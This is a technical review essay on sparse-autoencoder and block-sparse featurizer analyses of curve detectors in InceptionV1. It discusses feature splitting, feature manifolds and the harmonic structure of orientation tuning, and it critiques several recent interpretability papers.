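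But the larger penalty didn't help when one feature occurred only together with the other, or when the two tended to exclude each other. It isn't clear which case applies to n/359, because a single curve can't face both ways but a small circle contains both curves. The mixing also arose because the SAE had too few features. When it had one for each true feature, it separated them even if they were correlated. Gorton's SAE had a feature for each of the two curves, so a shortage of features doesn't obviously explain why it also learned one for both.

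Absorption leads to the opposite interpretation. Every left curve is also "a left or right curve", so the double feature is general and the two single-curve features are specific. If the double feature is real, a stronger sparsity penalty could cause the single-curve features to absorb it.

Sparser dictionaries are also not always more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. Their SAE design directly sets the average number of active dictionary features.

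- With 11 active, the SAE learned the true features.
- With 18, it learned many of them correctly, but also some mixtures.
- With 5, every dictionary feature was affected by mixing.

With both limited to 5 active features, the faulty dictionary had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features (4.88), so the problem wasn't visible in the reconstruction error. Comparing three SAEs with increasing penalties can therefore show how the dictionary changes, but not which version is closest to the network.

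Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing the directions within each dictionary, because in their artificial data the average overlap between directions was lowest at the correct sparsity. One could calculate this average for Gorton's three SAEs. But the true features in the artificial data were at right angles, and features for neighbouring curve orientations probably aren't, so the lowest overlap might be a poor guide to the correct sparsity here. Fel and colleagues consider the large number of separate curve features an artefact of the SAE.

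The highest activation is also a limited measure, since it depends on a single image. It would help to know how much each of the three features contributes to the average activation of n/359, and whether neurons in mixed4a distinguish the left curve from the right. I suspect the split is partly real, because the branch clearly contains information that separates the two curves. The L1 experiment adds little evidence about whether the network itself uses the double feature.

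### Why curve neurons share a branch

All the mixed3b features described so far come from an SAE trained on its 5×5 branch, which contains all 30 of the layer's known curve-related neurons. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues report similar groupings elsewhere. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black and white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10⁸.

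The earliest known example of branches specialising is AlexNet, whose designers split its first two layers into two branches so they could train it on two graphics processors. One branch learned black-and-white edge filters and the other learned colour detectors. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet or train other networks with split early layers.

Branches may give a physical boundary to groups of neurons that would form anyway. Voss, Goh and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and found that the largest pattern in how the neurons connect separated colour from black and white.

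Gorton originally expected dictionary features to follow these branch boundaries too, reasoning that a network with limited space should represent each feature in the branch with the smallest filter that can capture it. If so, training an SAE on one branch would save computation without cutting off part of any feature.

### Features spread over several branches

Gorton later tested this assumption by training an SAE on all four branches of mixed3b together. For each feature, Gorton measured how much of its direction lay in the 5×5 branch, ignoring negative weights. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, and some other features had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features.

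The 5×5 branch has 20% of the layer's neurons, so 80% of a feature's positive weight is far more than an even spread would put there. But even the most concentrated feature had about a fifth of its positive weight in other branches, where the OpenAI group had found no curve-related neurons. So neurons that nobody classified as curve-related seem to help represent curves.

Gorton concluded that superposition across branches is much more significant than expected, but the weights alone don't establish this. A neuron in the 3×3 branch that detects boundaries of any shape will also fire on curved ones, and an SAE can lower its penalty by including that neuron in the curve feature's direction. The neuron would then have a positive weight even if it didn't help distinguish curves from other shapes.

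Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, acknowledge a similar ambiguity in language models. They found features spread over several layers, which is consistent with superposition across layers, but one layer could also produce a feature that the next amplifies. They suggest that circuit analysis would be the best way to distinguish the two explanations.

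An SAE trained on one branch can't find a feature that has almost no weight in that branch. For example, Gorton's SAE for mixed3a covered only the 3×3 branch, so it received no activity from the nine black-and-white detectors.

It can also merge features that differ only in other branches. Suppose two features have the same component of length 0.8 in the 5×5 branch, and components of length 0.6 at right angles to each other in the other branches. Their full directions have a dot product of 0.64, so an SAE for the whole layer could separate them, but they are identical within the 5×5 branch. The remaining double feature of n/359 could be an example, if neurons in other branches help separate its two curves.

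Gorton argues that these omissions don't invalidate the features found in a single branch. That argument is reasonable for the curve features, which are unusually concentrated. It's less certain for the boundary feature f/95, because a feature that looks generic within the branch might be part of several more specific features in the whole layer.

Training one dictionary on all the branches avoids this problem, but may require more computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared a joint dictionary for the layers of an 18-layer language model with a separate SAE for each layer. The joint dictionary achieved a much lower loss with the same total number of features, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

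### Animals in the 5×5 branches of mixed4

Bozoukov used the whole-layer approach to study branches in the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE had 16 times as many features as its layer had neurons and was trained on about a billion activation vectors. Bozoukov took the ten longest vectors from each photograph.

To reduce the number of features that never activate, Bozoukov also tied the encoder to the decoder, so that each feature uses the same weights for detection and reconstruction. However, tied weights rule out the simplest way of splitting a double curve neuron, in which the encoder subtracts another neuron's activation and the decoder direction leaves that neuron out.

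The features most associated with the 5×5 branches changed from layer to layer:

| Layer | Typical features in the 5×5 branch |
|---|---|
| mixed4a | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b | Animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left |
| mixed4c | A mixture of animal poses and more general animal features |
| mixed4d and mixed4e | Particular species, especially dogs |

The result for mixed4a agrees with what Voss, Goh and colleagues had suspected from that layer's neurons. Bozoukov also found that colour features in mixed4d tended to have a large share of their weight in the 1×1 branch.

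These are only examples, and because ImageNet contains many photographs of animals, animal features might be common in every branch. To show that the 5×5 branch specialises in them, one would have to compare how often they occur there and in the other branches, as Voss, Goh and colleagues did for curve-related neurons.

The measure of concentration also needs a baseline. Bozoukov describes one mixed4c feature as specialised because neurons in the 5×5 branch account for around 40% of its norm. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, or 12.5%. If this is the usual Euclidean norm, which is calculated from squares, a direction spread evenly over all the neurons would have √0.125, or about 35%, of its norm in that branch, so 40% is barely more than an even spread. The animal-part features in mixed4d, at 40% to 60%, are somewhat more convincing examples of specialisation.

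Bozoukov also argues that the 5×5 branches of successive layers are connected. In the main example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to a more general animal feature in mixed4c, which leads to features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. To find these links, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most related to a feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the dictionary feature closest to it. Removing a whole activation vector deletes everything the layer represents at that position, so the change in the next layer may have little to do with the feature. Subtracting only the feature's contribution would be a cleaner test.

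Specialisation may also weaken later in the network. In Gorton's preliminary experiments, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, but in mixed5b, the last Inception layer, only a small fraction of features were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

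## Curve features as points on a circle

The dictionary features fill some of the gaps between the ten curve neurons, but this doesn't settle how many curve features mixed3b has, and there may be no definite number. Cammarata and colleagues described separate neurons that together span all orientations, and Gorton found more curve features. If the network represents orientation as one continuous property, each neuron or dictionary feature is a point on a circle, and a larger dictionary can always add more points, so the arrangement of the features matters more than their number.

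A feature manifold is a continuous curve or surface in activation space whose points represent the values of one property, such as orientation. Gorton published the note *Curve Detector Manifolds in InceptionV1* in 2024, and an October 2024 paper by Gorton cites it in one sentence as evidence that curve features form a manifold.

The forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more generally for studying how features are arranged. If the descriptions of an SAE's features contained all the important structure, a map of the feature directions should look random, but such maps show rich patterns. The argument is weaker for curves, because descriptions such as "curve facing 40 degrees" and "curve facing 50 degrees" already put the features in order. But they leave out how close the two directions are and what the network does with a curve at 45 degrees.

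### Orientation as an angle, strength as a length

Chris Olah described what a feature with several dimensions should look like in July 2024, in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. *Toy Models of Superposition* had defined features as directions, which combined two claims: that each feature has only one dimension, and that features behave linearly. Olah considers linear behaviour much more important, and gives it two parts:

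- Composition as addition: when two features are present, their vectors add up.
- Intensity as scaling: a stronger instance of a feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions. The simplest example for curves is a circle in a plane, where a curve with orientation θ and strength s adds the vector s(cos θ, sin θ) to the layer's activity. Each orientation has its own ray from the origin. Rotating the curve moves the vector around the circle, and weakening the curve shortens it. A dictionary feature for curves at 60 degrees is then one of infinitely many equivalent rays.

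Olah thinks one could probably also describe any such manifold as a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together, but he prefers the manifold description because it captures continuity. For example, if a network represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it represents the week continuously.

For curves, this test is too easy to pass. Every operation in InceptionV1 is continuous, so the layer's activity must trace a closed loop in activation space as a drawn curve turns gradually through 360 degrees, even if the layer contains only ten unrelated detectors. The shape of the loop would be more informative, since the activity might change at a steady pace as the curve turns, or stay near a few orientations and move quickly between them. The uneven petals of the ten neurons suggest the pace isn't steady.

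A circle in a plane is also too simple for mixed3b. If curves at 60 and 180 degrees appear at the same position, their vectors add up to the vector for one curve at 120 degrees, and the vectors for two opposite curves cancel. Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so they can't cancel like this. The vectors for opposite curves can be at most at right angles, which happens when the curves excite entirely different neurons. If the activity is zero when no curve is present, a full circle of distinct rays therefore needs at least three dimensions.

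The extra dimensions make orientations easier to tell apart. In a plane, the vectors for two curves 36 degrees apart have a cosine similarity (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) of 0.81. With ten evenly spaced neurons and the cosine model of their responses, it is only about 0.5.

Olah expected something like this. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, and a network may need to distinguish them better than the simplest embedding allows. The manifold may therefore bend through more dimensions than its shape requires, and small components that look like noise could be essential for keeping the right distances between points. However, he was not at all confident that his definitions would last.

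*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this bending with a toy circle of 150 vectors. Each vector should be similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest, which is easy in 150 dimensions. Projecting the vectors onto the best five dimensions makes the circle ripple, so the similarity between two vectors falls below zero and rises again as they get farther apart around the circle.

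Their main result comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that counts the characters in the current line to break lines at the right width. They found ten dictionary features that each respond to a range of counts, and compared them to curve detectors. The average activity for each count lies along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Two of the ten features are active for most counts, and a reconstruction from all ten follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

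Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the activity for one count with the average activity for another, within those six dimensions, and this changed where the model broke lines. The equivalent test in InceptionV1 would be to replace the activity for a curve at one orientation with the activity for another, and check whether neurons in mixed4a respond as though the curve had rotated.

### Predicting activity after a rotation

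Gorton's October 2024 paper includes rotation in the dictionary's training to study how features are arranged. The group crosscoder uses the activity for an original image to predict the activity for all 32 rotated and mirrored versions, with rotations 22.5 degrees apart. Since mixed3b has 480 neurons, the crosscoder receives 480 numbers and predicts 32 × 480 = 15,360.

If x₀ is the activation vector for the original image, x is the long vector that joins all 32, and x̂ is the crosscoder's prediction of x, training minimises the average of

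‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖.

This is the SAE loss, except that the strengths fᵢ depend only on x₀, and each direction dᵢ consists of 32 blocks of 480 numbers, with one block for each version of the image. Gorton trained the crosscoder for one pass through ImageNet, with ten positions from each photograph and λ set to 3 × 10⁻⁷. The positions all came from inside a circle around the centre of the grid, because rotation causes errors near the edges.

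If a feature represents arches, its block for the original image should point towards the neurons that respond to arches, and its block for the image rotated by 180 degrees should point towards the neurons that respond to bowls. The 16 rotation blocks of one curve feature are therefore 16 samples from around the curve manifold, and a single feature describes how the layer's activity changes as a curve rotates.

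The blocks also make it possible to recognise two features as rotated copies. Gorton defines the similarity of features i and j as

S(i, j) = max cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, g(dⱼ) is the direction of feature j with its blocks in a new order, and the maximum runs over all 32 rotations and reflections g. Suppose there were only four quarter turns, and an arch feature had the blocks (A, B, C, D). A bowl feature would have the blocks (C, D, A, B). A direct comparison pairs A with C and B with D, and may find little in common. Moving the bowl's blocks along by two places gives a perfect match. For a reflection, g swaps the rotation blocks with the mirror-image blocks and reverses their order, since a mirrored image turns the other way.

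Gorton compared the blocks within individual features to find their symmetry. Curve features match themselves only after 360 degrees, while the line feature f/295 also matches itself after 180 degrees, or eight blocks. The result mainly confirms that the method works.

To look for families, Gorton mapped all the features with UMAP, which places similar items close together. The clusters largely matched the families that the OpenAI group had proposed. Some clusters were also ordered internally, such as one of "divots and corners" that ran from angular shapes to curved ones. On a similar map for Gorton's ordinary SAE of the whole layer, the boundaries between families were less distinct.

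The comparison between the two maps isn't entirely fair, because Gorton used the rotation-aware similarity S in UMAP for the crosscoder but plain cosine similarity for the SAE, which has no blocks to reorder. The clearer clusters may therefore come as much from the similarity measure as from the dictionary. The paper's appendix describes a way to correct for this by recording each SAE feature's activations on all the rotated versions of many images and reordering those activations instead. Gorton had worked on that approach before turning to crosscoders but left out the results. Gorton also judged the clusters by eye and reported no measure of how well they separate.

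### Cutting a circle into any number of pieces

Each feature in an ordinary SAE has one direction, so the SAE cannot represent a circle with a single feature. It can only approximate the circle with several features. Researchers call this tiling when each feature is active on a small stretch of the circle.

Suppose that n directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle with radius 1, and that only the nearest one is active for each point. If a point is φ radians from the nearest direction, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The angle φ ranges from −π/n to π/n, so the mean squared error is

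(n/2π) ∫ sin² φ dφ = 1/2 − n sin(2π/n)/(4π).

The SAE can also reconstruct every point exactly by mixing the two directions on either side of it. The L1 penalty is then proportional to the sum of the two strengths, which averages (n/π) tan(π/n).

| Directions | Error with one active | Sum of strengths with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.003 |

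Both columns improve with every additional direction, even though two coordinates describe each point on the circle exactly. Doubling the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter. Because the improvement never stops, a count of curve features may reflect the dictionary more than the network.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained real SAEs on points from an artificial circle and found the same behaviour. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into successively smaller arcs. The total loss fell slightly with each increase, and the SAEs could use dozens of features on the circle before the loss levelled off.

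### When tiling displaces rarer features

Michaud and colleagues were more concerned about what else a dictionary of limited size might miss than about circles. If cutting a common manifold into smaller pieces lowers the loss more than learning a rare feature does, training will favour the smaller pieces.

Suppose curves appear at 10% of positions, and another pattern of the same strength appears at 0.02%. Going from 8 curve features to 16 lowers the average squared error by 10% of 3.7 percentage points, which is 0.0037, or about 0.0005 for each added feature. A feature for the rare pattern would lower it by at most 0.0002, so the extra features go to curves. But going from 16 to 32 lowers the error by only about 0.00006 for each added feature, so a feature for the rare pattern is then the better choice.

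Michaud and colleagues generalize this trade-off with a two-exponent model. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α makes rare features rarer relative to common ones. The loss on a manifold with n dictionary features is proportional to n^−β, so when β is small, the loss keeps falling slowly as features are added. The model assumes that each dictionary feature serves only one network feature and that different network features lie at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate these assumptions, for example through absorption.

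If α is smaller than β, the number of network features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger discovers only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold took up so much of a 100-million-feature dictionary that the SAE discovered only 3 million network features.

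By this account, the circle of curve orientations looks harmless, because its squared error falls roughly as 1/n², which corresponds to β = 2. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at between about 0.5 and 0.7 from SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2, though they regard these values as speculative. Manifolds with more dimensions are a greater concern. On the surfaces of artificial spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling with 10,000 features.

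But every point on those hollow spheres was the same distance from zero, as if every curve were equally clear. When the distances varied between 0.5 and 2, extra features stopped improving the SAEs at about two per dimension, which would be four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider varied distances more realistic, and say this is probably the strongest argument against the problem.

The difference may come from how the encoder works. Eight features can divide a circle of radius 1 if each takes the dot product of the input with its own direction and subtracts a threshold of 0.92, so that it fires only within 22.5 degrees of that direction. A curve of half the strength then has a dot product of at most 0.5 and activates no feature, while a curve of twice the strength activates two or three. Four features that point up, down, left and right need no threshold and rebuild curves of every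 strength exactly.

Gorton's SAE learned features that each respond to a narrow range of orientations, even though real curves vary in strength, which might lead an SAE to use only a few features for them. This may be because the curve manifold in mixed3b doesn't lie in a plane. With more dimensions available, an encoder can isolate a short stretch of the manifold at any curve strength by subtracting the activity of neurons on either side. Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how rippled manifolds would affect their results.

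If many features tile one manifold, neighbouring directions should be almost parallel. They also trained an SAE with 7,680 features on InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, and a meaningful fraction of its features had a very high cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour. This was rare in the Gemma SAEs. Some of those SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE they investigated, those features' neighbours never activated.

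The InceptionV1 result fits tiling but doesn't establish it, because the SAE may have learned some features twice. The L1 penalty does little to prevent this, since two identical features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. The similarities also cover all kinds of features, not just curves. If the curve features lay on a circle in a plane, neighbours would need to be less than about 14 degrees apart for their similarity to exceed 0.97, so the SAE would need at least 26 of them. Testing the features on drawn curves could distinguish the two explanations, because duplicates would respond most strongly to the same orientation and tiles to successive ones. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs lose many rare features to tiling.

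### How SAEs divide manifolds in practice

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, measured how SAEs divide manifolds, using artificial data and a language model. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold, and the same group is active at every point.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own region, and features for different regions rarely fire together.
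- In dilution, many features overlap in each region, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

They count shattering and dilution as forms of tiling. By their definition, capturing a circle takes two directions, because two directions span a plane. But an SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point of a circle around zero.

For the artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of points from four of them. They trained SAEs with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. To test whether an SAE had captured a manifold, they selected the few features that best explained it and measured how much of its variance those features could reconstruct.

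Capture was best with about four active features. The SAE shattered the manifolds with fewer and diluted them with more. But groups of features that fired together matched the true manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 active features. This is closer to the expected number, since four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average.

They trained SAEs of five designs on the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and studied its activity for properties such as temperature, age, colour and the day of the week. The variance explained by a group of features levelled off only when the group had many more features than the manifold had dimensions. They concluded that these SAEs dilute manifolds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company where most of the team work, gives an example from the temperature manifold, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects"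 fires at one end and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other.

Some features cover more than one stretch of a manifold. In most of the SAEs, some features for years fired on every year with the same last digit, while others indicated the decade. The last-digit features resemble a double curve neuron. An SAE can therefore produce features with two peaks while tiling a manifold, which is another possible explanation for the feature of mixed3b/n/359 that responds to both left and right curves.

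Bhalla and colleagues did not test InceptionV1, but its ten curve neurons seem to fit their description of dilution better than their description of shattering. If the neurons were evenly spaced and each responded up to 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, each neuron's range would overlap with those of four others but not with those of the remaining five. Curve features in a large dictionary might be closer to shattering, because a sparsity penalty favours narrower ranges.

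Two of their Llama results would be worth checking on curves. When they compared different SAEs, individual features matched poorly, but the features' combined activity on a given manifold matched well. If this also holds for mixed3b, repeat runs of Gorton's SAE would probably divide the same circle at different orientations, and we would learn little about the network from the exact angle of a feature in one of the gaps.

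They also found that the similarity of two features' directions was a poor guide to whether the features belonged to the same manifold, because features that cover distant parts of a manifold may point in unrelated directions. Statistics about which features fire together, or avoid firing together, grouped the features more clearly. This test was small, with three features for each of three manifolds, but it offers another explanation for the indistinct families on Gorton's map of the ordinary SAE, because that map relied on the similarity of directions.

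Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved geometry in networks "abundant and undeniable" and includes Gorton's 2024 work in it. That seems fair for the language models in which researchers moved activity along a manifold and saw the output change accordingly, as Bhalla and colleagues did when, for example, they moved Llama's activity from Wednesday to Thursday. For InceptionV1, the crosscoder and the similarities between directions only describe the activity of mixed3b. Neither experiment changed a curve's position on the circle to see how later layers respond.

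Even when a manifold clearly exists, recovering it from an SAE means regrouping its fragments after training, which Bhalla and colleagues regard as a workaround. Goodfire has since developed block-sparse featurizers, which learn small groups of directions together so that one group can represent a whole manifold.

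## One feature for curves of every orientation

In *Structuring Sparsity*, published in June 2026, Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer (BSF) on InceptionV1 and found a single unit that responds to curves of every orientation. This unit is their main evidence that the curve neurons and the SAE's curve features are fragments of one continuous representation.

### Sparsity over groups of directions

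The method assumes that activation space contains many low-dimensional manifolds, and that each activation vector x is a sum of points, one from each of a few of these manifolds. If a position in a photograph contains a curve and a colour contrast, one point might represent the curve's orientation and another the two hues. Decoding x means finding which manifolds contribute and where the point lies on each, but only the choice of manifolds should be sparse.

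The sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE counts every active direction, so it is lower when the SAE approximates a point on a circle with one nearby direction than when it reconstructs the point exactly with two. Fel and colleagues think this is why SAEs tile manifolds.

A BSF groups its directions into blocks of b and counts active blocks, so using all b directions of a block costs no more than using one. Fel and colleagues derive this rule from a simple probabilistic model. Each block is zero with probability 1 − π, and otherwise its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball. If the data also contain Gaussian noise with variance σ², the most probable code minimises

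½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − π) · V / π),

where V is the volume of the ball. The rarer the blocks or the noisier the data, the more a block has to improve the reconstruction before it is worth activating.

Finding the exact minimum would mean searching through a vast number of combinations of blocks, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. For curves they used the Grassmannian BSF, named after the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. It works as follows:

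1. Rescale the activation vectors to a standard average size.
2. For each block g, take the dot product of x with each of the block's b directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Multiply the results by γ, a learned number that all blocks share. This gives b coordinates, z_g, which can be negative.
3. Compute the length of z_g for every block. Keep the k blocks with the largest lengths and set the others to zero.
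4. Rebuild x by multiplying each remaining coordinate by its direction and adding up the results. The encoder and decoder are tied, meaning that they use the same directions.
5. Adjust the directions and γ to reduce the squared error. Every 20 training steps, restore the right angles within each block.

An extra term in the loss trains the next k blocks in the ranking to rebuild whatever the first k missed.

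For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, one block covers the first two and another covers the last two, and γ is 1. The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0) gives the blocks lengths of 1 and 0.3. If k is 1, the BSF keeps the first block and returns (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The first block's length, 1, indicates how strongly the feature is present. Unlike an SAE feature, which has only a strength, the block also has an angle, about 53 degrees, which indicates where on the manifold the point lies.

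### A check on artificial data

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on data that fit their assumption exactly. They placed 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, half line segments and the rest curved or flat shapes such as circles, disks, spheres and helices. Each of the 300,000 training vectors was the sum of points from four shapes. For every shape, they picked the block whose activity best predicted when the shape was present, and measured R², the fraction of the variance in the shape's contribution that this block reconstructed.

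The three BSF designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.99 for a decoder given the true subspaces. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.53, even though Fel and colleagues used as many of its best-fitting directions as each shape needed, such as two for a circle. If an SAE has divided a circle among many directions, the best two reconstruct only part of the circle.

The test favours BSFs, because the data have the structure they assume and contain no noise. Fel and colleagues also report each method at its best settings, but nobody knows the right settings for InceptionV1. In the test, one of the BSFs did best with four-dimensional blocks and four blocks active at a time, which closely matches how Fel and colleagues made the data.

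SMixAE, another method whose units have several dimensions, provides more persuasive evidence for block sparsity. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues let its coordinates be negative and applied their rule for selecting blocks.

### The curve block

Following Cammarata and colleagues, Fel and colleagues tested InceptionV1 with synthetic curves at orientations from 0 to 360 degrees. One 16-dimensional block was active at every orientation. Its radial tuning curve is a single connected region instead of the set of petals that the neurons and SAE features produce.

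They say only that the curve neurons are in InceptionV1's "early layers" and don't name the layer they trained the BSF on. It was probably mixed3b, since they compare the block with Gorton's features and the neurons from 2020. They also don't report how well the BSF reconstructs InceptionV1's activity, how many blocks it has, or how many can be active at once.

The last number matters because "active" only means that a block is among the k largest. A drawn curve on a plain background contains little else, so a curve block could be among them even when its response is weak. Suppose the block contained just the ten curve neurons. In the cosine model of their responses, its length would be about 1.1 at every orientation if the neurons were evenly spaced, but only 0.25 in the middle of an 80-degree gap, where the block could still be active. Activity at all orientations therefore doesn't show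 that the representation is equally strong at all of them.

A larger problem is that the block has more dimensions than there are curve neurons. The ten neurons span only ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block could hold all of them even if they were unrelated detectors. Fitting the family into one block is therefore not enough to show that the network represents orientation continuously. The result is still informative, because training could have spread the curves over several blocks and apparently didn't.

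Fel and colleagues argue that there are so many SAE curve features because of an artefact of SAE training. That may well be right, but it can't explain why InceptionV1's curve neurons also each respond to a different range of orientations. Those neurons were trained without an SAE's sparsity penalty, and later layers receive their activations directly.

### Fourier modes and tuning width

As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activation vector traces a closed loop, m(θ). Fel and colleagues split this loop into Fourier modes, also called harmonics:

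m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where m₀, p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors. The first harmonic completes one cycle per full turn of the curve. The second completes two, so it is the same for an arch and a bowl, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. These three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance.

Higher harmonics let a later neuron pick out an orientation more sharply. Let t be the angle between a curve and the neuron's preferred orientation. A weighted sum of the first harmonic alone can produce only a multiple of cos t, which falls to half its peak at 60 degrees. If the neuron also uses the second harmonic at half the weight, its response is cos t + 0.5 cos 2t. This has a peak of 1.5, so it falls to half when

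cos t + 0.5 cos 2t = 0.75.

Because cos 2t = 2 cos² t − 1, the equation becomes cos² t + cos t = 1.25. The solution is cos t = 0.725, or t ≈ 44 degrees. Adding the third harmonic with a weight of one third narrows the response further, to about 35 degrees.

A weight of 0.5 is realistic, since the second harmonic's amplitude in the block is √(18.3/58.9) ≈ 0.56 times the first's. A negative bias before the ReLU could also narrow the response, but the neuron would then not respond to faint curves.

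Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe the harmonics as a property that nobody had documented before and interpret them as symmetries the model has learned. However, any closed loop has a Fourier decomposition, and harmonic ω winds around exactly ω times whatever the network does. Only the sizes of the harmonics could be evidence of something more.

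### Would separate detectors produce the same harmonics?

Fel and colleagues checked that the higher harmonics weren't noise. They kept the first harmonic of the activity entering the block and replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, drawn independently at each of 1,800 orientations. After the block, the second and third harmonics each held only 0.04% of the variance, while the real values are hundreds of times larger.

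This rules out noise, but noise that changes at random every 0.2 degrees is a weak rival. A stronger one is a set of separate curve detectors with bell-shaped responses. If all the responses have the same shape, each harmonic's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its coefficient in that shape. The neurons' preferred orientations make no difference, because moving a bell around the circle changes the phase of each harmonic but not its size. For the cosine model, the coefficients are proportional to

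4 cos(45° · ω) / (4 − ω²), or π/4 when ω = 2.

| Share of variance in each harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity entering the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| The block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 34.3% |
| Separate detectors, cosine model | 45.2% | 31.4% | 16.3% | 5.6% | 1.5% |

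The first three rows are measurements by Fel and colleagues, except for the last column, which is the remainder after the first four harmonics. The bottom row comes from the formula, and its values are close to those for the activity entering the block. The model is only a rough description of the neurons, so the close match is partly luck. But the model shows that ordinary curve detectors, each responding over about 90 degrees, would produce harmonics of roughly this size without any additional structure.

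The harmonics are therefore real, but they seem to carry the same information as the width of the petals. They are also consistent with a continuous representation, since overlapping detectors around a circle are a good way to represent a continuous property. We can't tell from the harmonics whether the network contains anything beyond such detectors.

### Neurons that repeat every 180 degrees

Fel and colleagues also argue that certain families of curve-detecting neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360 because they read from the second harmonic. They credit Olah and colleagues with observing the 180-degree repetition.

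The citation doesn't fit the claim well. Olah and colleagues reported that some families, including edge and line detectors, repeat after 180 degrees because of symmetry, but they described the curve detectors as ten copies spread around the full circle. Line detectors repeat after half a turn because a line looks the same after half a turn, so the geometry of curves isn't needed to explain it.

Fel, Kowal and Byun's blog post attributes the observation to a different article, the OpenAI group's overview of InceptionV1's early layers. The closest match in that group's work is the echo, a weaker response to the opposite orientation in curve neurons before mixed3b. Because the echo is weaker, these neurons' responses don't really repeat after 180 degrees. If a neuron's response is A cos t + B cos 2t, its response to the opposite orientation is (B − A)/(B + A) times the peak. An echo of 30%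 therefore requires B to be about 1.9 times A, so the response would contain both harmonics. The block's ratio of B to A is 0.56, which makes the response to the opposite orientation negative, consistent with the absence of echoes in mixed3b.

If the block is in mixed3b, neurons in earlier layers can't receive input from it, because activity flows only forwards. At most, they could have a similar mixture of harmonics in their own layer. A better candidate within mixed3b is the double curve neuron n/359, which responds to both left and right curves. If its two responses were equal and exactly 180 degrees apart, its combined response would contain only even harmonics. Fel and colleagues don't report the harmonics of individual neurons, which would test their claim most directly.

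### Who chose 16 dimensions?

The researchers chose the block size in advance and allowed far more dimensions than a circle needs, to see how many the block would use. The first three harmonics occupy up to six dimensions, two for each, and account for 89% of the variance.

However, the Grassmannian BSF doesn't penalise a block for using all its dimensions. In the theory, λ grows with b because the volume of the ball depends on b, but this design has no λ and keeps k blocks of equal size. Filling spare dimensions can only improve the reconstruction. The curve block may therefore also represent curvature, colour or something unrelated to curves, and a test that varies only orientation wouldn't reveal this.

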